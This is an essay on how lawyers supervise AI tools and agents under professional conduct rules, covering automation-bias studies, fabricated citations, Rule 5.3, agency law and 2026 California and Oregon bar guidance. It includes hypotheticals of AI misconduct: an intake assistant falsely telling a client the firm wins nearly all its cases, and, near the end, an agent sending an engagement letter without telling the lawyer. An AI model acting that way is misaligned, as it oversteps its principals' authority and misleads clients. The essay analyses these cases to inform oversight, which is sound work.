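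A randomised study at the University of Minnesota involved about 100 law students and no planted errors. In the last task, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, everyone used AI to revise a memo they had written without it. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some of those with strong drafts made them worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that they had 20 minutes for the task. The four professors who ran the study advise lawyers against using AI when short of time or tired, which is when many will most want the help.

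### Fabricated citations in court

When the ABA's committee wrote Opinion 512, it could cite a study in which specialised legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Varun Magesh and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, according to UNC Law Library, but they tested products sold in 2024. The range is therefore too old to help a lawyer decide how much to check in late 2026.

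More recent error rates differ a good deal between tools. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three on Indian contract law and counted the errors they made with high stated confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that the legislature had since amended. These differences support the ABA committee's view that the amount of checking should depend on the tool. Because all three tools made confident errors, a lawyer also can't use a tool's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

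Court decisions also provide evidence of what got past the check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK alone by late October.

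The quarterly totals in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

He may well be right about both, but the decline could shrink. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly totals cover the whole database, subtracting them from 2,334 leaves about 940 decisions from before 2026. Charlotin must then have added more than 200 older decisions after that December count, and the totals for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

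But a very large number of filings involve AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. A few hundred cases a quarter worldwide is a small share of the filings that involve AI.

But the database can only include errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. An invented case is the easiest error to notice because anyone can look it up. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. A brief that cites a real case for something the court never held can look like ordinary legal writing. If models invent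 fewer cases but keep making subtler mistakes, the count will fall even if lawyers check no better than before.

### Checking less, and checking better

Defenders of output review can reply that most of this evidence is about people who check everything the same way or hardly check at all. A trained reviewer who picks out what needs attention might do much better.

Software can do part of the checking, leaving lawyers to look for the faults that only they can find. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation for which Hicks writes, offers a tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. It catches invented cases in seconds, but the free service doesn't check whether a case supports the point, which Hicks leaves to a careful reader. Spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client.

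*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations helped when checking the machine's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, but otherwise they could make things worse. That fits the experience with legal citations, where a link to the actual case makes checking quick. It suggests that firms should focus on making errors easy to see.

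Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system partly on this principle and tested it in a randomised trial of 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the system improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The same was true in an earlier trial of doctors who used GPT-4 to decide on treatment. If human review doesn't improve the average result, the reason for it must be that it catches rare dangerous errors or makes someone accountable, and these trials weren't designed to measure either.

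The effect of training is less clear. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken their 20-hour course, and the planted errors still worsened their performance. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, though, so they might have done even worse without the course. In the Indian study, law students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey was conducted at a single point in time and relied on self-reports, but it seems believable that being caught out once by a fabricated citation teaches students more than a lecture does.

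Professional experience helps more reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study from before language models in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists were much harder to mislead, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to build trust. Testing a summariser on 60 contracts and finding no errors could build a lawyer's trust in a similar way.

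For an agent, selective review means deciding beforehand which steps a person must review before the agent continues. The law firm might let the assistant ask for dates and police reports freely, but hold back any message that mentions a deadline, a fee or the strength of a case. Audit guidance calls such stops control points. With them, a person again checks the messages that can do the most harm before anyone relies on them, and has few enough checks to do each one carefully.

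Holding messages for review only works if the software recognises which ones to hold. "You still have plenty of time" is about a deadline, but a simple filter would let it through because it contains neither the word "deadline" nor a date. The firm could use a second model to sort the messages, which would probably catch this one. The lawyer would then be relying on that model's output without checking each result, and would have to test the model on a sample of messages.

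## Supervising a machine under rules written for human assistants

A lawyer who relies on software without checking every result is much like one who relies on a paralegal. Few lawyers reread every email a good paralegal sends. They take responsibility for the work by choosing, instructing and supervising the person who does it, and a model rule of American legal ethics has covered this since 1983. Several bars and commentators now apply the rule to AI, though its drafters had people in mind.

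### What Rule 5.3 requires

The ABA's Model Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with. *Good Help* (Fucile, 2024), a column in Washington State's bar magazine, gives a court case for each of the rule's three paragraphs.

- **Paragraph (a)** applies to the lawyers who manage a firm. They must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that nonlawyers' conduct is compatible with the lawyers' own duties. In *Daines v. Alcatel* (2000), a firm hired a paralegal from the other side's lawyers and screened the newcomer from the case only after they had started work. The firm avoided disqualification, but only after depositions and a hearing.
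- **Paragraph (b)** applies to whoever directly supervises the nonlawyer, and requires reasonable efforts to the same end. In *Richards v. Jain* (2001), lawyers never told a paralegal what to do on finding the opponent's privileged emails. The paralegal viewed 972 of them and moved them into the firm's database, and the court disqualified the firm.
- **Paragraph (c)** makes a lawyer responsible for the nonlawyer's conduct itself. It applies if the lawyer ordered or knowingly ratified the conduct. It also applies if a lawyer in charge learned of it while the harm was still avoidable and failed to take reasonable action. In *In re VanDerbeek* (2004), a sole practitioner lost her licence because she learned that her office manager was overbilling clients and didn't correct it.

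Paragraphs (a) and (b) require effort but not success. Paragraph (c) depends on knowledge, which the model rules define as actual knowledge, though a tribunal may infer it from the circumstances.

The knowledge requirement fits an agent badly. If late at night the intake assistant wrongly tells the woman who had the car accident that she has plenty of time left to sue, nobody at the firm knows. Paragraph (c) would apply to a lawyer who reads the message the next morning and does nothing, but a lawyer who never opens the log will not have the knowledge the paragraph requires.

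Paragraph (b) removes most of the advantage this seems to give a lawyer who doesn't look. In *In re Trejo* (2008), an assistant used a law firm's trust account for a personal check-kiting scheme. The lawyer neither knew about the scheme nor took part. Washington's Supreme Court disciplined him anyway, because he knew he had "completely abdicated all responsibility" for the account to his assistant. A lawyer who connects an agent to the firm's mailbox and never checks what it sends has done something similar, if the rule covers software.

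### From employees to outside services

The rule's official comment mentions secretaries, investigators, student interns and paraprofessionals. In *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008), the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the rule to outsourcing, with examples ranging from a local photocopy shop to a group of foreign lawyers drafting patent applications. The committee advised lawyers to consider checking references and investigating the provider's background. A lawyer might also ask an agency how it hires, look into the security of its premises and "perhaps even its recycling and refuse disposal procedures", or visit in person.

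The committee also connected supervision with confidentiality. Twenty years earlier it had said that a firm ordinarily needn't tell clients about temporary lawyers. In 2008 it explained that it had assumed the firm would have close control over the temporary lawyer, who would be "subject to discipline or even firing for misconduct". A firm that outsources work typically has no such control over the people doing it, so it must get the client's informed consent before sharing confidential information with them.

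In August 2012 the ABA added outside services to the comments on Rule 5.3. The revisions changed the commentary but not the binding text, according to ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*. The new comment also appears in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants*. The comment's examples include an investigative service, a document management company, a printer and "an Internet-based service to store client information".

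Carolyn Elefant, who writes for lawyers in solo practice, objected to the storage example on her blog MyShingle in 2011. She argued that the rule was meant for human providers, whom lawyers can and should actively monitor, and that banking, phones and online storage are "passive" services that don't involve the same human discretion. She also pointed out that a sole practitioner lacks the bargaining power to make a vendor change its service, which is still true of AI vendors. But an AI agent that decides what to ask a prospective client and whether to offer a meeting exercises a kind of discretion, even if it isn't human, so under her distinction it is closer to a paralegal than to a phone line.

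In 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA) also changed "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" in the title of *Rule 5.3*. On the podcast Technically Legal (2021), the ethics lawyer Jim Doppke argued that this matters for AI, because software can be assistance without being an assistant. Fucile disagrees. He says that the ABA changed the word to stress that the rule covers independent contractors as well as employees, and that the rule is clearly about human nonlawyers. He would deal with AI through the duties of competence and confidentiality.

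The drafting history favours Fucile, but the storage example shows that the rule was never only about individual people. One way to reconcile these is to read the rule's word "person" as including companies, as lawyers routinely do. The company that stores a firm's files is a person in this sense, but its storage software is not. On that reading, the rule covers a lawyer's dealings with an AI vendor without treating the AI as an assistant.

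### What Opinion 512 says about supervision

The supervision section of the ABA's Opinion 512 is mostly about people, though the opinion is often cited for the claim that AI counts as a nonlawyer assistant. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on using generative AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's lawyers and nonlawyers meet their professional duties when they use it. Supervisors must also see that those people are trained, including on the risks.

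The committee then repeated the precautions for outside providers from its outsourcing opinions, such as checking references, asking about hiring practices and signing confidentiality agreements. It added that these concepts "also apply to GAI [generative AI] providers and tools".

The words "and tools" extend the precautions beyond the vendor, but applying some outsourcing precautions to a tool doesn't make it a nonlawyer under Rule 5.3. A firm might check references before buying a safe, for example, without treating the safe as an employee.

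Murray (2026), in *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy*, nevertheless reports a "broad and firm consensus" among ethics authorities that an AI tool or agent should count as nonlawyer assistance. He cites Opinion 512 for the claim that lawyers must treat AI tools as they would nonlawyer assistants, but the committee that wrote it didn't go that far. He also cites a North Carolina opinion, and other states support his view, some more firmly than others.

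The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, issued in January 2024, explicitly compares generative AI to a nonlawyer assistant. It acknowledges that the state's version of the rule defines such an assistant as "a person", but finds that many of the standards for nonlawyer assistants "provide useful guidance" for generative AI. Lawyers must have policies for AI as they do for staff, and must review its work in situations similar to those where they would review a paralegal's. The bar compares the dangers of relying on AI to those of relying on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants".

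The bar described this as an argument by analogy. The analogy is most useful for client intake, where a Florida opinion already covered human interviewers. Interviewers must say that they are not lawyers, ask only for facts, and refer legal questions to a lawyer. Under those conditions, the intake assistant could ask the woman for the date of her accident, but it could not tell her how long she has to sue, because that is a legal question for a lawyer.

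The Arkansas Supreme Court put the idea into a binding rule with *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), which took effect on 11 December 2025. The amendments replaced the word "person" in Rule 5.3 with "nonlawyer assistance", which a new comment defines to include services performed by "technological tools such as generative artificial intelligence platforms". California's bar mentions supervising "technological agents" in a footnote, and Oregon's bar also applies Rule 5.3 to AI.

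Grace Wynn, a legal ethics lawyer, argues that when AI causes a violation, disciplinary authorities must decide whether the lawyer's responsibility is personal or supervisory (HWG, *Grace Wynn Shares Insights on Agentic AI and Legal Ethics*, 2025). This classification can change the outcome of a disciplinary case.

Suppose the intake assistant falsely tells the woman that the firm wins nearly all its accident cases. The model rule against misleading communications about a lawyer's services applies even if the lawyer didn't know the statement was false. If the software is the lawyer's instrument, the lawyer has arguably made the statement and broken that rule. If it is a supervised assistant, the lawyer can reply that the firm chose it carefully, instructed it properly and checked its messages regularly. Treating the software as an assistant may therefore give the lawyer a better defence,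 even though it sounds stricter.

The Arkansas judges seem to have recognized this. They added a paragraph to the preamble of the state's rules so that using "non-human assistance" does not excuse or mitigate a violation. A lawyer there can presumably still cite reasonable efforts in answer to a charge of poor supervision, but not to a charge of breaking some other rule.

### What supervising a person relies on

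Even where the rule clearly covers software, a lawyer still has to know what supervising it involves. The law firm Joseph Hollander saw "little doubt" that an AI program doing client intake would count as a nonlawyer assistant, but thought that working out how to train and supervise it might be harder than applying the rule. North Dakota Courts publish a comment that divides supervision into instruction, monitoring and review. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes prints the ABA's wording, under which the effort required of a lawyer who uses an outside provider depends partly on the provider's "education, experience and reputation". Most of these tasks and criteria have some counterpart for software, but not always a good one.

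Of the supervisory duties, instruction carries over best to a machine. The law firm can write Florida's conditions for human interviewers into the assistant's standing instructions, which the assistant receives again with every email. The firm can also test those instructions on 200 invented inquiries before any real client writes in, which would be impractical with a paralegal.

A language model may not follow its instructions, which are part of the text from which it predicts its next words. If an AI assistant must never write to insurance companies, blocking their addresses is more dependable than telling it not to. Instructions may also fail to cover a situation. The paralegal in *Richards v. Jain* could have stopped at the first privileged email and asked. An agent might do the same, but the firm has to test whether it does.

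Training is harder to carry over from human assistants to AI. Doppke thinks that lawyers who use AI must supervise the algorithms' training to ensure accuracy. A small firm can't do that, because the vendor trains the model and has no reason to let a customer with six lawyers direct the process. The firm can correct the assistant's mistakes, but while a paralegal will usually remember a correction the next day, the assistant will retain it only if it goes into its instructions or some stored memory.

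References can be better evidence about software than about a person. A former employer's praise describes how somebody worked in a different office, perhaps years ago. If 500 firms run the same version of an intake assistant, each can describe the product a buyer would get. Their references are useful only if they gave the assistant instructions and access similar to what the buyer would give it, because a reference for an assistant that drafts replies for a lawyer is weak evidence about one that sends them.

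Unlike a human assistant, the software can't be deterred by fear of punishment. Rule 5.3 already allows for part of this difference, because under its comment lawyers should take into account that nonlawyers "are not subject to professional discipline." But a paralegal can still lose a job or reputation, and a dishonest one can go to prison. A firm can switch off its intake assistant to prevent further mistakes, but that possibility gives the assistant no reason to be careful beforehand.

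The vendor can lose customers, lawsuits and its reputation, which is the best argument for aiming supervision at the vendor, as the outsourcing opinions do. This pressure is weak if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a few months' fees, or if the firm is one small customer among thousands.

A supervisor can also ask a person why they did something. People give self-serving answers, and some lie, but a supervisor can press them and compare their story with what colleagues remember. With an agent, the log, if it is complete, shows that the assistant read the woman's email, checked the calendar and sent a reply, but not why it thought she had plenty of time. The lawyer can ask the model, but its explanation may be plausible without matching whatever produced the original message.

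Scale also changes the supervisor's job. A paralegal who misunderstands how filing deadlines work affects only their own files, but an AI assistant with the same misunderstanding will repeat the mistake in every similar inquiry until somebody notices. The firm can then find every affected message with a search and fix the instruction once, which is much easier than retraining twelve people.

Noam Kolt is more pessimistic in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which draws on the economics of principal–agent problems. These arise when one party works for another who can't observe everything it does and may not share its interests. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions very quickly and on a large scale. He proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and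 to settle who is liable for it.

A fair objection is that the economic model concerns conflicting interests. An intake assistant that misreads a date is mistaken rather than disloyal, and better incentives would not fix the mistake. The firm can also test the assistant before use and record everything it does, which is more monitoring than employers have ever had over staff. The objection loses some force if training has given a system aims that its users did not intend. The records are also useful only if a person or another program reviews them.

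### Instrument or agent in law

Rule 5.3 governs whether a lawyer faces discipline, while other law determines whether the firm is bound by an assistant's promises or must pay for the assistant's actions. That law is fairly settled for human assistants. Under agency law, a lawyer may be liable for errors an assistant makes within the scope of their employment (Richmond, 2012).

American lawyers considering software usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. Because a program can't consent, the *Restatement* says that computer programs are, "at present", instrumentalities of the persons who use them. If a program malfunctions, even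 in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, uses "electronic agent" in a different sense, to mean a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, and a program can also form one with a human being. The act's comments call the electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. They also anticipate that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition.

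The Florida Bar warns that a chatbot might create a lawyer–client relationship without the lawyer's knowledge, because that relationship traditionally depends on what the client reasonably believes. If the intake assistant promises to take the woman's case, the promise can therefore bind the firm even if no lawyer saw it.

The woman could end up worse off if the assistant were considered the firm's agent in the full legal sense. A principal can sometimes escape a promise by showing that the agent had no authority to make it and that the other party had no good reason to think otherwise. The other party can then usually sue the agent, who implicitly vouched for having the authority by acting for the principal. If the agent were a program, there would be nobody to sue. Treating the assistant as an instrument avoids this problem because an instrument has no authority to exceed.

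However, a company that supplies AI can be an agent, an issue raised in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every one turned him down. He sued Workday in a federal court in California, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Because the employers made the hiring decisions, he had to explain why Workday was liable. He argued, among other things, that it had acted as their agent.

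In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let that argument go ahead. American anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers handed a traditional part of hiring to Workday by letting it reject some applicants and recommend others. As alleged, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed provisionally as a collective action on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated or that it was its customers' agent.

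The alleged agent in the case is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, and its software is the means by which it allegedly did the job. The case is therefore compatible with the *Restatement* and doesn't show that courts will treat AI as an agent, though people sometimes cite it as a sign that they will. The reasoning also depends on statutes that mention agents, so it may not apply to legal ethics. If it did, a vendor that runs a law firm's intake as a service would look like a nonlawyer the firm had retained, which Rule 5.3 covers as written. A firm that buys the software and sets it up itself has no such vendor to supervise.

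In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid having to settle what the software is. Much of the law depends on intent, which they say AI programs lack, so they propose applying objective standards such as reasonable care. The law already uses these standards where the outcome isn't meant to depend on a state of mind. The people and companies who design and deploy the programs would be responsible for them, as employers are for human agents.

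This suits Rule 5.3 fairly well, since paragraphs (a) and (b) already require reasonable efforts. A sceptic could say that the word "agent" then adds nothing. If the firm set up its intake assistant carelessly, ordinary negligence law covers that without comparing the assistant to a risky employee. The comparison matters only if the firm was careful and the assistant still did something that would be careless in a person. Ayres and Balkin's approach would then need a standard of care for the program itself. It isn't obvious what that should be, because an assistant that never forgets an appointment but occasionally misunderstands a simple sentence is not much like any paralegal, reasonable or unreasonable.

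### Whether the existing rule is enough

Murray thinks the profession should apply its existing rules carefully rather than write new ones. He says supervising an agent has two technical requirements, observability and traceability. Observability lets a supervisor see the agent's steps and reasoning while it works, and traceability lets the supervisor later reconstruct from logs how it reached a result. Without both, he argues, a lawyer can't second-guess the agent or find the source of an error.

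These are sensible things for a firm to demand from a vendor, and "reasonable efforts" is flexible enough to include them, but they don't come from the rule. Nothing in Rule 5.3 or its comments would lead a lawyer to ask for a state history or a record of tool calls, whereas the comments would lead one to ask about education and reputation. If the rule is sufficient only with a list of engineering requirements added, much of the guidance comes from the list. Vendors may also be unable to deliver the observability a firm asks for, because the reasoning an agent displays may not be what determined its action.

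In Murray's example, one error involves several duties of supervision. A junior lawyer uses an agent for a complex task and misses a serious error in its work. Under Rule 5.1, which covers subordinate lawyers, the partner is responsible for supervising the junior lawyer's review, and under Rule 5.3 for supervising the agent. The firm's managers are responsible for the policies and vetting behind both. Murray concludes that firms need firm-wide governance because case-by-case supervision won't be enough.

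A second paper by Murray, *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law* (2026), adds risks that have no close parallel among paralegals, including failures that cascade from one agent to another. Suppose the intake assistant passes the woman's details to a medical records company's agent, which passes them to a third agent. Paragraph (b) of Rule 5.3 applies to a lawyer with "direct supervisory authority", and no lawyer at the firm has that authority over the third agent or knows it exists. Monitoring won't help much once the details have left the firm. Before switching the assistant on, the firm has to decide which systems the assistant may contact and what it may tell them.

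## Acts an agent may not perform alone: bar guidance of 2026

In 2026 several American bars began making some of these decisions for their members by listing acts that an agent may not perform until a lawyer has reviewed them.

### The court's letter and the bar's answer

On 22 August 2025, the Supreme Court of California sent the State Bar a two-paragraph letter, which Mohebbi and Brewer attached to their report. The court directed the bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 guidance into the official comments on the rules of conduct, and adding any guidance that new developments called for, including on lawyers' use of "agentic AI" tools. The court described these as automated programs that plan and carry out tasks towards a defined goal "without or with minimal human intervention".

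The bar's ethics committee reconvened its AI working group, added outside experts and watched live demonstrations of agents. It then wrote the section on agents for the non-binding *Practical Guidance* of May 2026 and separately drafted changes to the comments on six rules: competence (1.1), communication with clients (1.4), confidentiality (1.6), candour towards courts (3.3), and the supervision of lawyers (5.1) and of nonlawyer assistants (5.3).

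The State Bar of California's summaries of the drafts list no changes that mention agents. The court had raised agents in connection with the comments, but the bar has addressed them in its guidance, which is less authoritative. In their report, Mohebbi and Brewer defend the general approach, explaining that the committee would rather remind lawyers of their existing duties until AI raises problems that the current rules don't adequately address.

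The proposed comments would put specific AI obligations into California's rules for the first time, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Like earlier guidance, the March 2026 draft calls for output review, but in firmer language. Under the draft, lawyers "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use in representing a client.

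The committee dropped that sentence after the first consultation. The June draft requires lawyers to exercise professional judgement about "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. It still expressly requires them to verify the legal authorities they cite, whether to a court, a client or anyone else.

The June wording suits agents better, though perhaps by accident. Choosing which mailbox an agent can open and deciding when it must stop and wait are aspects of using it, not outputs. But the wording is also vaguer, because it is harder for a lawyer to know whether they have exercised enough judgement about every aspect of use than whether they have verified an output.

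The committee loosened two other comments. On confidentiality, Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported that exposing client information to an AI system counted as revealing it in the March draft if this created a "material" risk of misuse, and that the June draft raised this to a "substantial" risk. On communication, the March draft required lawyers to tell clients enough about AI whenever it posed a significant risk or materially affected the work, while the June draft requires lawyers to evaluate what they need to tell clients.

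The comments are still not final. According to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page, the proposals are open for consultation again until 12 January 2027, nearly seventeen months after the court's letter.

### California's conditions for using an agent

The State Bar of California describes agentic systems as able to pursue goals, select tools and carry out tasks "without immediate human intervention". Its examples are client intake, revising pleadings over several rounds, preparing discovery responses (the answers and documents one side in a lawsuit owes the other) and coordinating document review. An agent can do the last three inside the firm and leave the result for a lawyer to release, but client intake consists of writing to strangers.

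The bar's main principle is that oversight must grow with autonomy. It offers no scale for measuring autonomy, but it lists what a competent lawyer has to understand about a system:

- how much autonomy it has, and of what kind;
- when it may act without a prompt;
- which data it can reach;
- which safeguards prevent errors and ethical violations.

Lawyers must also reassess the system periodically, because vendors change their models, and when they put it to a new legal use.

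The bar asks for "oversight mechanisms", and a mechanism can be a software setting. Preventing the intake assistant from emailing anyone except the person who wrote in might take an afternoon, and the restriction then applies to every message. If this principle required people to check every task the agent performed, it would cancel much of the benefit of autonomy.

The bar's guidance tells lawyers to limit an agent's access to email, client files, calendars and other internal systems, because a poorly configured agent might disclose one client's information in another client's matter. For example, an intake assistant booking a meeting for Thursday doesn't need access to a calendar entry showing that the lawyer is spending Wednesday with a trucking company whose driver has just hit someone. A calendar connection that shows only free and busy times removes the risk of disclosing that entry,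 without anyone having to review the assistant's messages.

For some acts, the bar requires a person as well.

| What the agent would do | What California requires |
|---|---|
| Make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings, or otherwise act as a representative | Meaningful lawyer supervision and review |
| Send client information outside the firm on its own | Appropriate safeguards and human review |
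| Send a document to a court | A lawyer's review and approval |
| File documents, communicate with a court or make representations for the lawyer, autonomously | Lawyers must not permit it |

As the guidance is worded, a trained paralegal could provide the "human review" of outgoing client information, while a court document needs a lawyer. The rule on court documents is the easiest to follow, because a firm can withhold the password for the court's electronic filing system from the agent, which leaves no borderline cases. "Substantive legal determinations" are much harder to prevent, because an agent can make one while sorting documents or answering a simple question about dates.

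### Supervision as part of competence

The committee explains in a footnote to the guidance that "supervision" has its ordinary meaning unless the text refers specifically to Rules 5.1 to 5.3. It adds that the duty of competence "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents".

The committee placed the duty in Rule 1.1, which avoids the question of whether software can be a nonlawyer assistant. California's Rule 5.3 still has "Nonlawyer Assistants" in its title, and its proposed comment concerns instructing human staff in their use of technology. The duty applies to sole practitioners and the most junior lawyer in a large firm, because lawyers must be competent even if they supervise no staff and manage nothing. The bar adds that subordinate lawyers must not use an agent in a way that breaks their own duties, even if a supervisor tells them to.

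But competence is in one respect a weaker basis for discipline than supervision. A lawyer violates California's Rule 1.1 only if a failure of competence is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. One ordinary lapse in monitoring an agent is therefore probably not a violation, although a false filing or leaked client file might violate another rule. Under the model version of Rule 5.3, by contrast, a supervisor who fails even once to make reasonable efforts has violated the rule.

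Agents also make it unclear what "repeatedly" means. If a lawyer writes one careless instruction about filing deadlines and the intake assistant then gives 300 people wrong information over three months, the lawyer has made one mistake but provided incompetent service to 300 people. A prosecutor would presumably stress the 300 messages and the months in which nobody looked at them.

### "All outputs, decisions, advice, and filings"

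The guidance describes agents as able to finish tasks without human review or approval, but it makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

Read literally, this leaves an agent almost nothing to do by itself. The intake assistant makes a decision even when it asks for the accident date before the police report. No lawyer could approve every such step for 50 inquiries a day, and the firm would do better with the old version that drafted replies.

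*California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026) makes a similar objection to the draft comments. Stephens asks whether a lawyer must audit every step an agent takes or only its final output. Checking every step means redoing the work, while checking only the output may miss errors in earlier steps. He predicts that if the strict approach spreads, it will make agents uneconomic without anyone banning them. It could spread because firms that work in many states may adopt California's limits everywhere.

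Stephens works for Steno, which sells technology to lawyers, so he has an interest in the answer. His article appeared on 2 July and quotes the March draft, which the committee had replaced three weeks earlier. The objection still applies to the *Practical Guidance*, which retains the word "all". One remedy he considers is an exception for agents that would require only a thorough check of the final output. By his own argument, that check would miss the buried errors.

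On a more workable reading, meaningful supervision doesn't have to cover each step. If lawyers had to approve every decision, the bar would have had no reason to single out legal determinations, advice and filings, and oversight couldn't increase with autonomy because it would already be at its maximum. The same passage on competence also calls for a lawyer's judgement on the outputs "used in providing legal services", which excludes a search whose results went unused.

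On this reading, a lawyer individually approves the acts on the bar's list before they take effect. For everything else, the lawyer approves a procedure beforehand, then checks samples and logs to see whether the agent is following it. The underlying idea, in *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026), is that a lawyer now supervises "a system of delegated decisions" rather than an answer.

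Reviewing only some outgoing messages takes much less time than reviewing all of them. Suppose each of the 50 daily inquiries leads to three outgoing messages. Reading all 150 at two minutes each takes five hours. If one message in five touches on a deadline, a fee or the strength of a case, and the firm holds only those for review, the reading takes one hour. The firm could send the other 120 without review if they consisted of questions that a lawyer had approved in advance.

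California's bar might not accept this, because its restriction on sending out client information expressly includes "automated communications", and a reply that mentions the woman's accident contains information about her. The best counterargument is that returning a person's own information to her reveals nothing to anyone else. A fixed question such as "When did the accident happen?" is safer because it contains no client information.

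The guidance also implies a limit to the workable reading. The bar warns that agents may "sequence legal steps" and "prioritize issues", so that automated processes come to shape strategy. Suppose an agent goes through 900 documents for a discovery response and picks out 40 that the other side is entitled to see. A lawyer who reviews those 40 and the covering response has checked the agent's whole output, but the important legal determination may be the decision to exclude document 612. To supervise that decision, the lawyer has to see some of the 860 rejected documents, for example a random sample and every one that the agent marked as doubtful.

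The intake assistant makes the same kind of decision when it doesn't offer someone a meeting. The bar says that AI may introduce unlawful bias when it screens clients, and that several agents working together can compound it. If the assistant were turning away people who write in broken English, the firm couldn't tell from its outgoing emails. It would have to compare the inquiries that led to a meeting with those that didn't.

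So California lets agents do a good deal of useful work on their own inside the firm. An agent could spend the night sorting those 900 documents, drafting the response, checking its citations and revising it twice, and a lawyer could review the result in the morning, along with a list of exclusions and the reasons for them. Agents that deal with outsiders get much less autonomy. This distinction seems reasonable, because an internal mistake can usually wait for the lawyer's review.

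A lawyer who relies on this reading still takes a risk, because it is hard to reconcile with the word "all". Morris's *Supplemental Public Comment* (2026), his August submission on the six draft comments, is headed "From Professional Accountability to Workable Oversight". The drafts make clear who is accountable, but a definition of meaningful supervision would have helped more.

### Oregon and the engagement letter

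The Oregon State Bar approved Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*, in February 2026, three months before California's guidance. The opinion addresses whether lawyers may use chatbots to communicate with clients or potential clients, and its answer is "Yes, qualified."

Most of the opinion is about chatbots on law firm websites, but it contains an unusually concrete account of how an agent can go wrong. A lawyer gives an agentic system the goal "engage a person to become a client". The system divides the goal into parts and creates further agents to handle them, with no human input. One agent gathers information about the person, another drafts an engagement letter (the terms on which a lawyer takes a case), and a third enters the information into the firm's client management system.

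One of these agents then works out that sending the letter would help turn the person into a client, and sends it without telling the lawyer. The person may reasonably believe that they now have a lawyer, which in Oregon can be enough to make them a client.

A lawyer checking the engagement letter for invented facts or bad law might find nothing to change, because the mistake was sending it before a lawyer had decided whether the firm wanted the case. The agent did what its goal called for and disobeyed no one, since nobody had told it that a lawyer must make that decision first.

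If the woman with the car accident receives such a letter at midnight, and the other vehicle belongs to that trucking company, a long-standing client, the firm may owe duties to both sides of the same dispute. It may also have learned things from her that prevent it from acting for the company, which can happen under Oregon's rules even if she never becomes a client. If nobody opens the log, she may miss her deadline while waiting for the firm to sue.

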